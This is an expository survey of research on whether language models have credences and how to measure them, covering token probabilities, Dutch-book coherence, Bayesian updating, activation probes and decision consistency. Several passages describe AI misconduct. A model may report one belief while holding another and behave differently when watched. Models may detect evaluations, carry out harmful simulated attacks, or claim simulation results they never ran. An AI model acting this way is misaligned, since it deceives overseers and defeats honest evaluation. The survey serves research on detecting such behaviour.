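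The wording of a prompt can also change which phrase a model is likely to use for the same judgment. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model assessing a patient. With one prompt, the model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. With another prompt that contains the same information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The two phrases mean the same thing here, and their total is 0.60 both times, but an observer who tracked only "urgent review" would think the model had become much less confident that the case was urgent.

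The observer also has to know who is supposed to be speaking. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is absurd if the speaker, Robin, is asserting it, but makes sense if Robin is reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then commenting on it. The models said the sentence made sense more often in the reading context, by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. They were judging Robin's words, but an observer has to make the same distinction about a model's output. If a user asks for a speech by a defence lawyer, the sentence "My client was at home" doesn't show that the model believes this.

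### The case against token probabilities

Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, that we should not treat token probabilities as probabilities about the world. They distinguish estimating a distribution from predicting a response. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a good estimate of the distribution gives heads a probability of 0.6. But someone who wants to predict as many tosses correctly as possible should always say heads. They would then be right 60 per cent of the time, whereas if they chose at random and said heads 60 per cent of the time, they would be right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time.

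Different stages of training encourage different behaviour. In pretraining, a model learns to match the distribution of tokens in a large collection of text. Its token probabilities then estimate how often people write something, which matches how often it happens only if people report events accurately and don't select which ones to mention. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. In the next stage, the model learns from examples of helpful responses, whose distribution differs from that of ordinary text. Many models are then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards individual responses. A model would maximise this reward by always giving the best response, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model.

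The right token probabilities also depend on what the user wants. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often writers use it next. But if the user asks which word is most likely to come next, and "are" is the most common continuation, the model should answer "are" with a probability close to 1. A user who wants the probability of an event needs something different from both.

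For the token probability to equal the event's probability when nobody has seen the outcome, two things must be true of the speaker that the model represents. The speaker's estimate has to be correct, and the speaker has to choose answers at random in proportion to that estimate. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to a speaker who always names the likelier side of the coin, and 0.3 to one who answers at random in proportion to a credence of 0.6 in heads. The probability of "heads" is then

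0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.

An observer who sees 0.88 can't recover the credence of 0.6 without knowing these weights. A credence of 0.52 also produces 0.88 if the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and so does any credence above 0.5 and up to 0.88 with suitable weights. On Wagner and Abend's account, we should therefore expect a model that gives its best answer to show what researchers often call overconfidence in token probabilities.

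They recommend asking the model to state a probability. Even a model that aims only at accuracy then has no reason to exaggerate, because the accurate answer is the probability itself. They accept that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. For example, the claims a model calls 80 per cent likely may not be true about 80 per cent of the time. But they regard this as a fault in the model's knowledge or reasoning that better training could correct.

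Dixon's experiments suggest that token probabilities can still be useful. Dixon groups phrases by meaning and uses cases with known answers to learn how the groups' probabilities correspond to the correct probabilities of the states they describe. For the patient, a total of 0.60 for urgent language might correspond to a probability of 0.51 that the case is urgent. With two models, these corrected estimates were better than the models' stated numbers, so the stated number is not always the most informative output. This is consistent with Wagner and Abend's main argument, since Dixon also rejects raw token probabilities as probabilities about the world.

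Both works are about getting good probabilities from a model, and Dixon does not claim to reveal its "true belief". A model that repeated a good forecaster's numbers would be just as useful, even if it had no credences of its own.

### What it would mean for a model to have credences

Keeling and Street ask what researchers mean when they attribute credences to language models, whether those credences exist, and whether current methods could measure them.

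They argue that researchers generally mean such claims literally. The claims can't just be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute credences about who directed a film, not only about which word comes next. The claims also do more than describe useful numbers that one can extract from a model, because many researchers say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and some warn that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person.

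On the second question, Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. A model can move around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout might explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language. Researchers can also use a model's internal states to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence it is processing is true. This suggests the model has some attitude connected with truth, but the attitude could be a yes-or-no belief, or even a desire that happens to be stronger for true sentences.

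The third question concerns measurement. A model may state different numbers in different runs, so a single number can't simply be its credence. The typical answer over many runs may be better evidence, as it is with people, but Keeling and Street say nobody has explained why it should reliably reflect a credence. To use token probabilities, the observer needs a rule for converting the probabilities of words into credences in propositions. For example, when asked "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.5, "absolutely" 0.1, "no" 0.2, "probably" 0.12, and irrelevant words such as "triangle" the remaining 0.08.

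| Rule for finding the credence | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the probability of "yes" | 0.5 |
| Add up all the words that mean yes | 0.6 |
| Divide that sum by the total for words that mean yes or no | 0.75 |

The first rule leaves out synonyms. Under the second, the credences in the statement and its negation add up to only 0.8. The third leaves out "probably", which is surely relevant to how confident the model is. But there is no obvious way to combine a 12 per cent chance of answering "probably" with a 60 per cent chance of answering yes. Even if there were, asking "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" could change all the numbers.

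These objections to reading credences from tokens still apply to more capable models. However, the worry about the missing explanation is less serious if a single hidden number predicts a model's answers to many different questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports that this is the case for the most capable models. An interpretationist would take such predictive success as a reason to attribute beliefs, whatever mechanism produces the answers.

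### Why a prompt is not a condition

Writing E in the prompt and then asking about H does not necessarily reveal a model's credence in H given E. A pretrained model conditions on the fact that a text begins with these words, which is different from conditioning on E being true. The friend's hint about the key raised the same problem. With a model, every feature of the text can be evidence about the writer, the task and the answer the writer expects.

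Suppose a model has credences of 0.5 in the desk, 0.3 in the car and 0.2 in the coat. The observer writes, "The key isn't in the coat. Where is it?" The model treats this text as equally likely to come from an ordinary conversation or a riddle. In an ordinary conversation, the desk has a probability of 0.625. In a riddle, where the obvious answer is usually wrong, it has a probability of only 0.2. The model's overall probability for the desk is

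0.5 × 0.625 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4125.

An observer who took this to be the conditional credence would conclude that the model thinks the car is likelier than the desk.

Even the tautology query is unreliable, because adding a tautology to a prompt can change the answers of a model whose credences are perfectly coherent. "The key is in the desk or it isn't" rules out no possible world, but people seldom write such a sentence without a reason. It might suggest that the prompt is a logic exercise or that the writer doubts the key is in the desk.

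After further training, a model's answer also depends on how it interprets the user's request. It might accept E as an assumption, check it or correct it. If E is "Sam left the key on the Moon", one model may work out what follows, while another may answer that E is very unlikely, which is sensible but does not express a credence given E.

The observer could avoid asserting E by asking for the model's credences in "H and E" and in E, then applying the ratio formula. This gives 0.625 for the desk given "not in the coat". A difference between this figure and the 0.4125 would not show the model was incoherent, because the two methods measure different things. The observer could also explain in the prompt how the information was chosen, and test whether irrelevant changes to the prompt affect the answer. In Dixon's experiments, the estimates were largely stable when the evidence was paraphrased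 but still depended on its order.

But models are easier to test than people in one respect. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. Unless the developer has added a memory, the observer can try "not in the coat" in one conversation and "not in the car" in another without the first affecting the second.

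### Whose credences are they?

Answers that the same model gives in separate conversations may not express the credences of the same believer. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the base model, a single instance of it (the model together with the text of one conversation), and a persona that the model adopts. In a separate essay, Wilder adds the model together with a system prompt (a set of standing instructions).

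Wagner and Abend discuss a model whose answers match a survey of American adults. Asked about the shape of the Earth, it answers "round" 80 per cent of the time, "flat" 10 per cent, and "not sure" 10 per cent. These frequencies are the same whether the credences belong to the base model or to a separate believer in each conversation. In the first case, we might say that the base model has some credence in a flat Earth. In the second, some believers are convinced that the Earth is flat, most are convinced that it is round, and perhaps none has a credence of 0.1.

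Wilder asks whether we should see a model that adopts conflicting personas as a platform for simulating several agents, or as one agent with beliefs beneath its personas. A contradiction between two personas may count against the coherence of an underlying agent, but if the model is a platform, the contradiction is no more incoherent than a disagreement between two people. An observer has to decide which view to take before chaining ratios from different conversations, since the result could otherwise be a probability function that no one holds.

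Smolin and Wilder suggest a way to test the alternatives. They let a model reason about a case, start several branches from that reasoning, and measure the model's beliefs separately in each. If the branches agree with each other more than with fresh conversations, the reasoning has produced an opinion specific to that conversation. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully as models reasoned, so it is sometimes useful to treat an individual conversation as the believer. They do not claim that this settles the general question.

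### Holding one function and reporting another

Even if the observer knows whose credences to look for, the model's answers may not be honest. Suppose one model assigns credence 0.5 to the desk, 0.3 to the car and 0.2 to the coat, and reports these truthfully. A second model assigns them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, but answers every question as the first would.

| Taken as given | Honest model's credence in the desk | Second model's credence in the desk | What both state |
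|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Desk or car | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Desk or coat | 0.714 | 0.143 | 0.714 |

In general, the observer sees the result of applying a reporting rule to the agent's credences. A model that holds P and reports it honestly gives the same answers as a model that holds Q and always reports P. Asking more questions won't distinguish them, and the second model will pass any test of coherence because P is a probability function. Its choices will reveal the difference if it acts on Q and looks in the coat first. But if it also acts as a holder of P would whenever anyone is watching, neither its answers nor its observed choices will distinguish it from the honest model.

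A model can misreport without intending to deceive. Training that rewards answers people like could teach it to state the usual expert opinion, while its actions depend on something else. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulations of a security incident, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. Models also often suspect that they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, in one safety test, six OpenAI models said so in their reasoning in 57 to 84 per cent of cases.

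An observer can encourage people to report their credences honestly by paying them according to a scoring rule. Under the Brier score, someone who reports a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² if the statement is true and 1 − x² if it is false. A person with credence 0.6 expects 0.76 for reporting 0.6, 0.75 for reporting 0.5 and 0.60 for reporting 1. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a model cannot receive the payment, and might not care about money if it could. Developers could use the score as a reward during training, but training changes the model, which may learn to state numbers that score well without revealing its earlier credences.

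### Looking inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing an output. They thought the models of 2024 offered too little behaviour to reconstruct beliefs from. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers now use models as agents on long tasks. This gives researchers much more behaviour to study, but there is still reason to examine a model's activations if it consistently misreports its beliefs.

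One tool is a probe, a separate and usually simple model used to infer from the activations whether the language model represents a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for a representation that plays the role of belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Why it is not enough or hard to test |
|---|---|---|
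| Accuracy | The beliefs a probe finds are mostly true on subjects the model should know about | Other properties, such as acceptance by scientists, coincide with truth on settled questions |
| Coherence | The beliefs are consistent, any credences roughly obey the probability axioms, and rewording makes no difference | Many other things are coherent too, such as what is true in some imaginary world |
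| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across different subjects | The pattern that marks truth can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, in the way it would rely on a belief, to produce its output | Nobody fully understands how the output depends on beliefs and other factors |

Herrmann and Levinstein show how a probe can meet one criterion and fail another. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that identified true sentences accurately, but their data contained no negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned to detect a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

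Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false, and changed its activations from the pattern that seemed to represent truth to the one that seemed to represent falsehood, or the reverse. If such changes systematically make the answers worse, the model was probably using the representation.

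Experiments like these could help identify a model that reports P but holds Q. Suppose a probe that does well on all four criteria gives the desk 0.1, while the model states 0.5. Suppose also that raising the probed value makes the model search the desk first but doesn't change the number it states. This would be good evidence of misreporting that an observer could not get from the model's ordinary answers.

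But the observer would still have to establish whose belief the representation was. To write convincingly as someone who thinks the Earth is flat, a model must represent what that person believes. Changing that representation would change the text, so it could pass a test of use even if it represented only a character's beliefs. The accuracy test does little to settle this, because it relies on questions with known answers, and on those a model's own beliefs, its stated beliefs and the beliefs of most experts are likely to agree.

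The four criteria also do not cover how beliefs should change. Herrmann and Levinstein mention conditionalization, but leave open whether a model's beliefs must follow it, or any other rule, within a conversation. A representation could therefore meet all four criteria without showing what the model would believe if it learned E. To find out, the observer would have to put E in a prompt and read the representation again, and the wording of the prompt could affect that reading too.

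## Do a language model's answers fit one probability function?

After deciding which of a model's outputs to read as credences, an observer can collect many of them and check whether one probability function could have produced them all. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that the answers of four models, including GPT-4, often broke the rules of probability in the same ways people's answers do. Later studies measure how far models' answers are from fitting a probability function, and test whether models revise their answers by Bayes' rule and act on the probabilities they state.

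### Betting against a model's forecasts

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The probability a model states for an event can be treated as the price, in pounds, of a ticket that pays £1 if the event occurs. De Finetti proved that a bettor who can buy or sell tickets at these prices can make a Dutch book exactly when no probability function fits all the stated numbers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the size of the guaranteed profit to measure incoherence.

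Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ the number of tickets the bettor buys on it (negative for tickets sold). Mᵢ(w) is 1 if the event happens in world w and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses the numbers bᵢ to maximise

the smallest value, over all worlds w, of the sum of bᵢ × (Mᵢ(w) − pᵢ).

The sizes of the bets may add up to at most 1. A linear program finds the best bets.

In one of the paper's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would be between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one, which brings in £0.0111 more than it costs. If the return falls in the wide range, the bettor receives a third of a pound and owes the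 same amount. Otherwise, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps the £0.0111 either way.

This profit also equals the distance from the answers to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance is the largest change to any one answer. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent, and no smaller adjustment would. Arnold and colleagues used the same kind of distance for incompatible conditionals.

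Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and divided the next day's return into four ranges. In separate conversations, they asked for the probability of each of the 14 combinations of these ranges that were neither impossible nor certain. They did this for 100 pairs of a stock and a date. The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, with an average profit of 0.002. On average, changing each answer by at most about 0.2 percentage points would have made its answers coherent. For the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, this figure was about 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

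The answers were less coherent when the questions had richer logical connections. Adding questions about two stocks jointly to questions about each stock raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024. Some increase was likely anyway, because extra events can never reduce the bettor's best profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight events. Sets that included every joint event needed to add up to one of the single-stock events gave a profit 0.001 higher than sets that did not. In a similar comparison across two days, the difference was 0.002.

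Irrelevant remarks had larger effects. The researchers added short notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and some increased the profit about tenfold. The worst notes were a remark that the person felt optimistic and an admittedly uninformed guess of 70 per cent. Random variation explains little of the model's incoherence, since 95 per cent of its answers were identical in all five repetitions.

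### Why different prompts can give different functions

Dragonevskiy (2026) argues in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that training a model to predict text can make its answers depend on wording even if the training succeeds perfectly. Suppose one author asserts H, another denies it, and each writes half of a collection of texts. The first author writes 70 per cent of the formal texts and 30 per cent of the informal ones. A perfect predictor will then give H a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. A bettor can buy a ticket on H at 0.3 and sell one at 0.7, for a profit of 0.4 whether or not H is true.

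Neither answer is a mistake about the texts, because style is evidence about the author. But a user's choice of style is not evidence about H. More data would not remove the difference between the answers, since the training never rewards a model for giving the same answer in both styles. Later training could reward this, so the argument doesn't show that every finished model has this fault.

The setting also matters in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), which asked three models about future events. It used ten scenarios to test each of three rules: equivalent descriptions get the same probability, exhaustive alternatives add up to 1, and an event is at least as likely as any event that implies it. When each question had its own conversation, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions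 were in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10 per cent of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in only one of the 30.

GPT-OSS-120B's answers were almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt. This shows that the model can apply the rules of probability, but it may be working out each answer from the others. An observer who asks all the questions at once could therefore recover a function that the model constructed for that conversation and would not use in the next one.

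### The same question in different forms

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a "typed-decision" model that answers a question with a probability instead of text. The 160 test items were sentence pairs and medical research questions, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. The researchers asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. They compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, reading Qwen's probabilities both from the first token of its answer and from the number it stated.

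| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total for "it is X" and "it is not X" | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Average distance of that total from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both, out of 480 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both, out of 480 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen's two sets of numbers err in opposite directions, so at least part of the incoherence comes from how they were read. Jev's errors were about five times what the variation between its repeated answers would produce in a coherent system. Jev's errors were mostly in uncertain cases, whereas Qwen's first-token answers were no more coherent at high confidence than at low.

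Jev can also choose among all three labels in one question, and then its probabilities always add up to 1. For a given label, these differed from its yes-or-no probabilities by 0.09 on average. Rescaling the yes-or-no answers to add up to 1 did not reduce the average difference, which was then 0.096. Each kind of question gives a usable probability function, but an observer would have to decide which answers to trust. Li and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning switched off, so their results may not apply when it reasons first.

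### Do models revise their answers by Bayes' rule?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models that had only been pretrained. In one example, they compared the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is", with and without an earlier sentence about preferring to read social observers. They also measured the probability each model assigned to that sentence when it came after a statement naming each author as the favourite. Under Bayes' rule, adding the sentence should change the log-odds between the two authors by the log of the ratio of these two probabilities.

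The two quantities were correlated in every model, and more strongly in larger ones, but the changes were too small. In the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested, the observed change was about 0.48 times the expected one, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 would roughly double them. This looks like the underreaction in Grether's rule, but even a perfect predictor of text could fail the test, because people may write the same two sentences more often in one order than the other. The models were also small by current standards, with at most about 15 billion parameters.

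Filbry and colleagues tested more recent models on an invented science problem. Each model had to work out which of eight classes a protein belonged to from the results of up to six experiments, and the prompt gave it the prior and all the other probabilities it needed. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct class was more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact answer after any number of results. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the output of simulations it had not run. When it could run code, it wrote a suitable program and matched the ideal agent.

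Success at this task shows that a model can carry out a Bayesian calculation with probabilities it is given, but not that it revises its own credences in the same way. Filbry and colleagues tested this more directly with a game of twenty questions. They asked each model how likely each answer would be for each animal, then compared the probabilities it later gave with those its earlier judgements implied. Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning, remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

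The way researchers ask a language model to update can change how close the update is to Bayesian. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that models updated in a nearly Bayesian way under some methods but seemed to use a learned rule of thumb under others. The rule of thumb often performed better than an exact calculation from the models' own probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities described the world poorly. An observer who applied Bayes' rule to such a model's stated probabilities would often fail to predict its conclusions.

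Other tests use the principle that a Bayesian can't predict the direction of their own next change of opinion. *Martingale Score* (2025) compares a model's confidence before it reasons with the later change in that confidence. If high starting values tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the model is becoming entrenched in its first opinion. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test, and Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of movement with uncertainty, to models searching for the best biochemical candidate. The results ruled out entrenchment. The models' prior beliefs seemed mostly gone after the first round of data. A second language model estimated these beliefs by reading the reasoning, so the estimates depend on its interpretation.

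A model's own answers can also change its probabilities. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), models answered the same multiple-choice question many times while seeing their earlier answers. A Bayesian's probabilities should stay the same on average, but the models' probabilities drifted in the early rounds.

A model can behave like a Bayesian without having a Bayesian's beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds and learn a user's preferences from the user's choices. Different beliefs about those preferences can lead to the same recommendation. One version of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the users' actual choices. The first agreed with the ideal assistant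 84 per cent of the time, and the second 69 per cent.

The researchers then used probes to estimate the beliefs encoded in each version's activations. The version trained on users' choices had learned more about the users than its recommendations reflected. Giving it the other version's encoded beliefs improved its recommendations, but not to the other version's level. It therefore had less accurate beliefs and also used beliefs less well, and an observer could not have separated these two faults from its recommendations alone.

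### Does a model act on the probability it states?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's stated probability could be the belief it acts on. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, ask it to diagnose the patient. If the stated probability reflects all the information about the disease that the model uses in its decision, also knowing the decision should not help us predict whether the patient has the disease.

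Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 0.3 probability of having a disease, and diagnoses it in 100 of them. If 30 per cent of the patients in each group have the disease, the model passes the test. If 45 per cent of those it diagnoses have the disease and 15 per cent of the others do, its decisions must depend on information that its stated probability leaves out.

A model that chose both its number and its diagnosis at random would also pass, so Yamin and colleagues add the requirement that, as the stated probability rises, the model shifts towards actions that are better if the disease is present. They prove that a model meets both requirements exactly when its behaviour matches that of some near-rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. This agent may make random errors and have any utilities that depend only on the action and whether the patient is ill. If its utilities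 could also depend on other details about the patient, every pattern of decisions would fit.

The experiments tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks with 200 cases each. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of task and model setting, the action carried some information about the outcome beyond the stated probability. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the outcome by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and 5 to 6 per cent for the others, though the average reduction was not clearly different from zero for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly in the wrong direction in one.

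Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's probability of disease equalled the average of its probabilities given each possible value of some further fact about the patient, weighted by how likely the model considered each value. The models often failed this test, including some whose actions matched their stated probabilities well. A model can therefore act consistently on each probability it states even when no single probability function fits them all.

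A model can pass the test while reporting its credences on the wrong scale. Suppose a model acts on its credence but always reports the square of it, such as 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. Each reported number corresponds to just one credence, and a higher number still means a higher credence. The model would pass both parts of the test, because the observer could explain its actions with different utilities. Yamin and colleagues also point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

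### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder ask whether a single number can predict how a model will answer many questions about the same case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas:

- deciding whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease
- judging whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf
- predicting which of two conditions in a social-science experiment will produce the higher average result

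For every case, each model answered 16 prompts, each in a separate query. In three of them it gave the probability of the event, once as a number, once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once by choosing among five ranges. The other 13 called for decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 expressed each of four thresholds (5, 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent) in three ways. For 20 per cent, the model might have to act if the probability was at least 20 per cent, treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or consider a bet that would win four points or lose one.

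Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden belief z, between 0 and 1, which affects all 16 answers. For each decision prompt, they fit two numbers, α and β, with β positive:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z.

They estimate these numbers from one set of cases. For each new case, they infer z from the three probability answers and use it to predict the 13 decisions, or infer it from the decisions and predict the probability answers.

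For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The weaker models were much less predictable. The formula also predicted the most capable models' answers well when the researchers tested it on a way of setting thresholds, or a whole subject area, that they had left out when fitting it. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

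The probability a model stated was usually a good substitute for the hidden number. For the best models, it had over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. For example, if those answers together ordered 90 per cent of pairs correctly, where chance is 50 per cent, the stated probability alone would order at least 86 per cent correctly.

However, one hidden number per case does not capture differences between conversations. In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, differences in a model's earlier reasoning accounted for roughly half of the variation in the probabilities it stated for the same case.

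Smolin and Wilder set the scale of z by assuming that the number a model states averages exactly z, with some variation. The decisions alone would not fix this scale, because the formula predicts the same decisions if we double the log-odds of every z and halve every β. A belief of 0.6 then becomes 0.692, and one of 0.8 becomes 0.941. The predictions also stay the same if we add a constant to all the log-odds and adjust α to match. The decisions would still show which cases the model considered more likely, but not whether its belief in a particular case was 0.6 or 0.692.

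An observer could also fix the scale with the instructed thresholds, by assuming that the model follows them. A model that acts half the time when told to act at 20 per cent would then have a belief of 0.2. Smolin and Wilder instead fix the scale with the stated numbers, which lets them test whether models follow the thresholds. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show, came close to following them. Weaker models often departed from the instructed threshold and used different thresholds for equivalent prompts, for example by requiring a higher belief before accepting a bet.

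Close agreement between stated probabilities and instructed thresholds is good evidence that a model uses the same scale for both, but that scale could still be distorted. Suppose a model reports a credence of 0.692 as 0.6 and, when told to "act if the probability is at least 60 per cent", acts when its credence is at least 0.692. It will appear to follow its instructions perfectly. The study also covers only one event in each case, so it does not test whether a model's underlying credences in several related events would form a probability function.

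### Choosing a function when the answers disagree

If a model's answers are incoherent, no probability function fits them exactly, so an observer who wants one has to choose a way of correcting the answers. Suppose that, in separate conversations, a model gives a probability of 0.5 that the key is in the desk, 0.38 that it is in the car and 0.32 that it is in the coat, which add up to 1.2.

| Method | Desk | Car | Coat |
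|---|---|---|---|
| Divide each answer by 1.2 | 0.417 | 0.317 | 0.267 |
| Keep the largest change as small as possible | 0.433 | 0.313 | 0.253 |
| Assume that each answer is pulled towards 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The last row uses the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgement that Zhu and Griffiths apply to language models. It assumes that the agent has a coherent underlying probability θ for each event, draws N imaginary samples using it, and combines them with a prior centred on 0.5. The average answer is then

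(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β),

where β is the strength of the prior. A total of 1.2 for three exclusive and exhaustive places implies that β is a third of N, which gives the credences in the table. The car is then 1.5 times as likely as the coat, compared with about 1.2 times under the other two methods.

An observer can partly test this assumption. It implies that the average answers for an event and its negation add up to 1, and that three separate answers about exhaustive alternatives add up to at least 1. In Li and colleagues' results, Qwen's first-token probabilities violate both conditions. The sums average 0.736 and 0.71, so the Bayesian Sampler can't be the right correction for those probabilities.

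When distance means the sum of squared changes, the nearest coherent function has a lower squared error than the original answers whatever turns out to be true, as Dragonevskiy explains. This is a practical reason to choose it. In the key example, this function is the second row of the table. But a correction can improve the forecasts without revealing what the model believed. If the model's answers were distorted versions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second row would be more accurate than the answers but would still not be the model's credences.

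Training a model to be coherent can create a similar problem. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a program that looked for Dutch books, which reduced the profit from betting on questions and their negations about a hundredfold. In half the runs, however, the models settled on coherent but uninformative answers until the training also rewarded calibration. Perfectly coherent answers may therefore have replaced whatever differences in confidence the model had before.

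Coherence tests can rule out some distortions that tests on a single event miss. The model that reports 0.692 as 0.6 halves the log-odds of its credence. It would report the negation as 0.4, so its two answers would add up to 1. The distortion would show up with three places if the underlying credences were coherent. Credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would become answers of about 0.5, 0.396 and 0.333, which add up to 1.23. But coherence tests can't detect that a model holds one probability function and reports another.
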